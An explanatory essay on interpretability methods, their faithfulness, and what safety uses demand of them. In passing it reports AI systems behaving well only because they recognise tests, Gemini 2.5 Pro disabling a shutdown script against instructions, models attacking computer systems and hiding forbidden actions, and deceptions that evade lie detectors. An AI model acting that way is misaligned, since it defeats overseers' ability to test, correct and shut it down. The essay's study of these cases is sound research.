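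A safety claim covers situations that nobody has tested, and two models with different mechanisms can behave identically in every test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests. It had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that represented awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The perfect score accurately measured the model's behaviour in tests but was misleading about how it would behave elsewhere.

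An approach called compact proofs formalizes this argument. Researchers use an explanation to help prove that a model's accuracy on some task is at least a certain value. They could do this without an explanation by running the model on every possible input, but this quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. A good explanation shortens the proof by showing which inputs the model treats alike. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, more faithful explanations have given tighter guarantees and shorter proofs.

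Compact proofs also handle unfaithful explanations well. The proof is about the model's real weights, so a wrong explanation leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. An attribution graph doesn't have this protection. However, nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

Full understanding may also be impossible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that it requires people to be able to grasp the important concepts in a model. They call this assumption explanatory optimism, without arguing that it is true. Researchers can disagree about how even small networks work. Two groups studied the same algorithmic task and published seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but the mechanisms they described contradicted each other.

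### Judging methods by what they achieve

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind drew a different lesson from the Sonnet 4.5 case. The researchers in that case had used a simple direction to fix a serious problem without a complete account of the model, and sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did no better. In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had stopped aiming for near-complete reverse engineering. It now prefers to choose a concrete safety-related task, try the simplest methods first, and judge them by the results.

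Their argument draws heavily on their experience with SAEs. They spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. In hindsight, they couldn't tell what a lower but still imperfect error meant. They learned more from practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. They still consider SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

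They also describe an investigation that needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had information that it would shut down before finishing them. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that the cause was confusion about which instruction mattered more. When they stated that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

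The new prompt's success is good evidence that unclear priorities contributed to the behaviour. It doesn't prove that the model had no other tendency to avoid shutdown, because a strong enough instruction might override such a tendency too. "The model was confused" is a claim about a cause, and it could be false even though the new prompt worked. So even on the pragmatic position, an explanation sometimes has to be faithful, though it doesn't have to be complete.

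Tasks can mislead in other ways. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that admit in their reasoning that they are lying. It could get a perfect score on a test and still miss every careful deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues more broadly that if interpretability tools have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, the projects that survive will be those that score well on the task, whether or not anyone understands the model better. A commenter on the DeepMind post added that Newton could not have said in advance what his mechanics would be good for.

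Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and they say that testing a surprising prediction from an explanation can count as a task. A demanding intervention experiment on a trace would then count too, which narrows the disagreement a good deal.

### What the laboratories' change of priorities means

A year later, Anthropic's team described a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long focused mainly on understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction.

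Lindsey says that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Lindsey also says that Claude models and others have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation drove the decision.

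None of these reasons shows that traces are unfaithful. A team can stop pursuing full decomposition because the work is slow, even if all its partial traces are correct. The DeepMind team recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who can make them easily. But the change suggests that the people who know these methods best don't expect a complete decomposition soon enough to meet their most urgent needs. The change also doesn't lower the standard for the explanations they still give. A wrong account of why a model attacked a computer system could do more damage than a wrong account of a rhyme, because it could lead to the wrong repair.

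Some newer tools also come with narrower claims. In October 2026, Anthropic presented the J++ lens, which reads out concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. For 17 × 6, such a lens might show that 60 and 42 were present before the answer, which would count against the lookup account. It would not show how the model got from those numbers to the answer.

It also would not show that the model used them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for an activation pattern to represent something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the model must use the information, and it must be possible to make the model mistaken about that thing by changing the pattern. A lens gives evidence mainly for the first condition. To test the others, a researcher could remove the 42 and see whether the answer gets worse, then replace it with 48 and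 see whether the answer becomes 108.

### What each use requires

| Use | What has to be right | What can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding leads | Enough suggestions to repay the time spent checking them | Any single step |
| Predicting behaviour | The predicted answers on the kinds of input that matter | The steps, if the real ones give the same answers there |
| Investigating an incident | The cause in dispute, in that case | Details that fit every rival account |
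| Certifying safety | Every route to the dangerous behaviour, on every input the claim covers | Only details that can't affect that behaviour |

The same tool can be good enough for one use and too weak for another. Introducing a July 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin describes the aim as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other methods to fill the gaps. That gives each concept an 81% chance of detection. Suppose a harmful plan involves five concepts and the tool misses each one independently. A monitor that needs to detect only one of them will succeed more than 99.9% of the time, but an explanation that needs all five will be complete only 35% of the time. If the tool instead detects nothing in one case out of ten, the monitor's success rate falls to 90%, and the missed cases may be the unusual ones that matter most.

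For prediction, researchers should test a trace on inputs unlike the ones it came from, because the real steps matter more there.

An explanation can leave much out and still be useful to an investigation if it is right about the point in question. Suppose an AI agent deleted a log file, and investigators want to know whether it did so to hide something or to free disk space. The agent had to find the file and write the command in either case, so errors in explaining those steps are harmless. The investigators need to know why it chose this file over another of the same size, and they can test that by changing what the agent believes about the log. A trace of one token may not be enough, though, because an agent's action can also depend on other software. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that an explanation of the model alone may not explain the whole system.

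Certifying safety is the hardest use because it requires showing that something won't happen. A single missed route can make the claim false, and that route may run through error nodes or through features that were inactive in every case anyone traced. Developers currently rely on other evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods don't require a complete account of the model's steps, but they can't provide the guarantee that such an account might.
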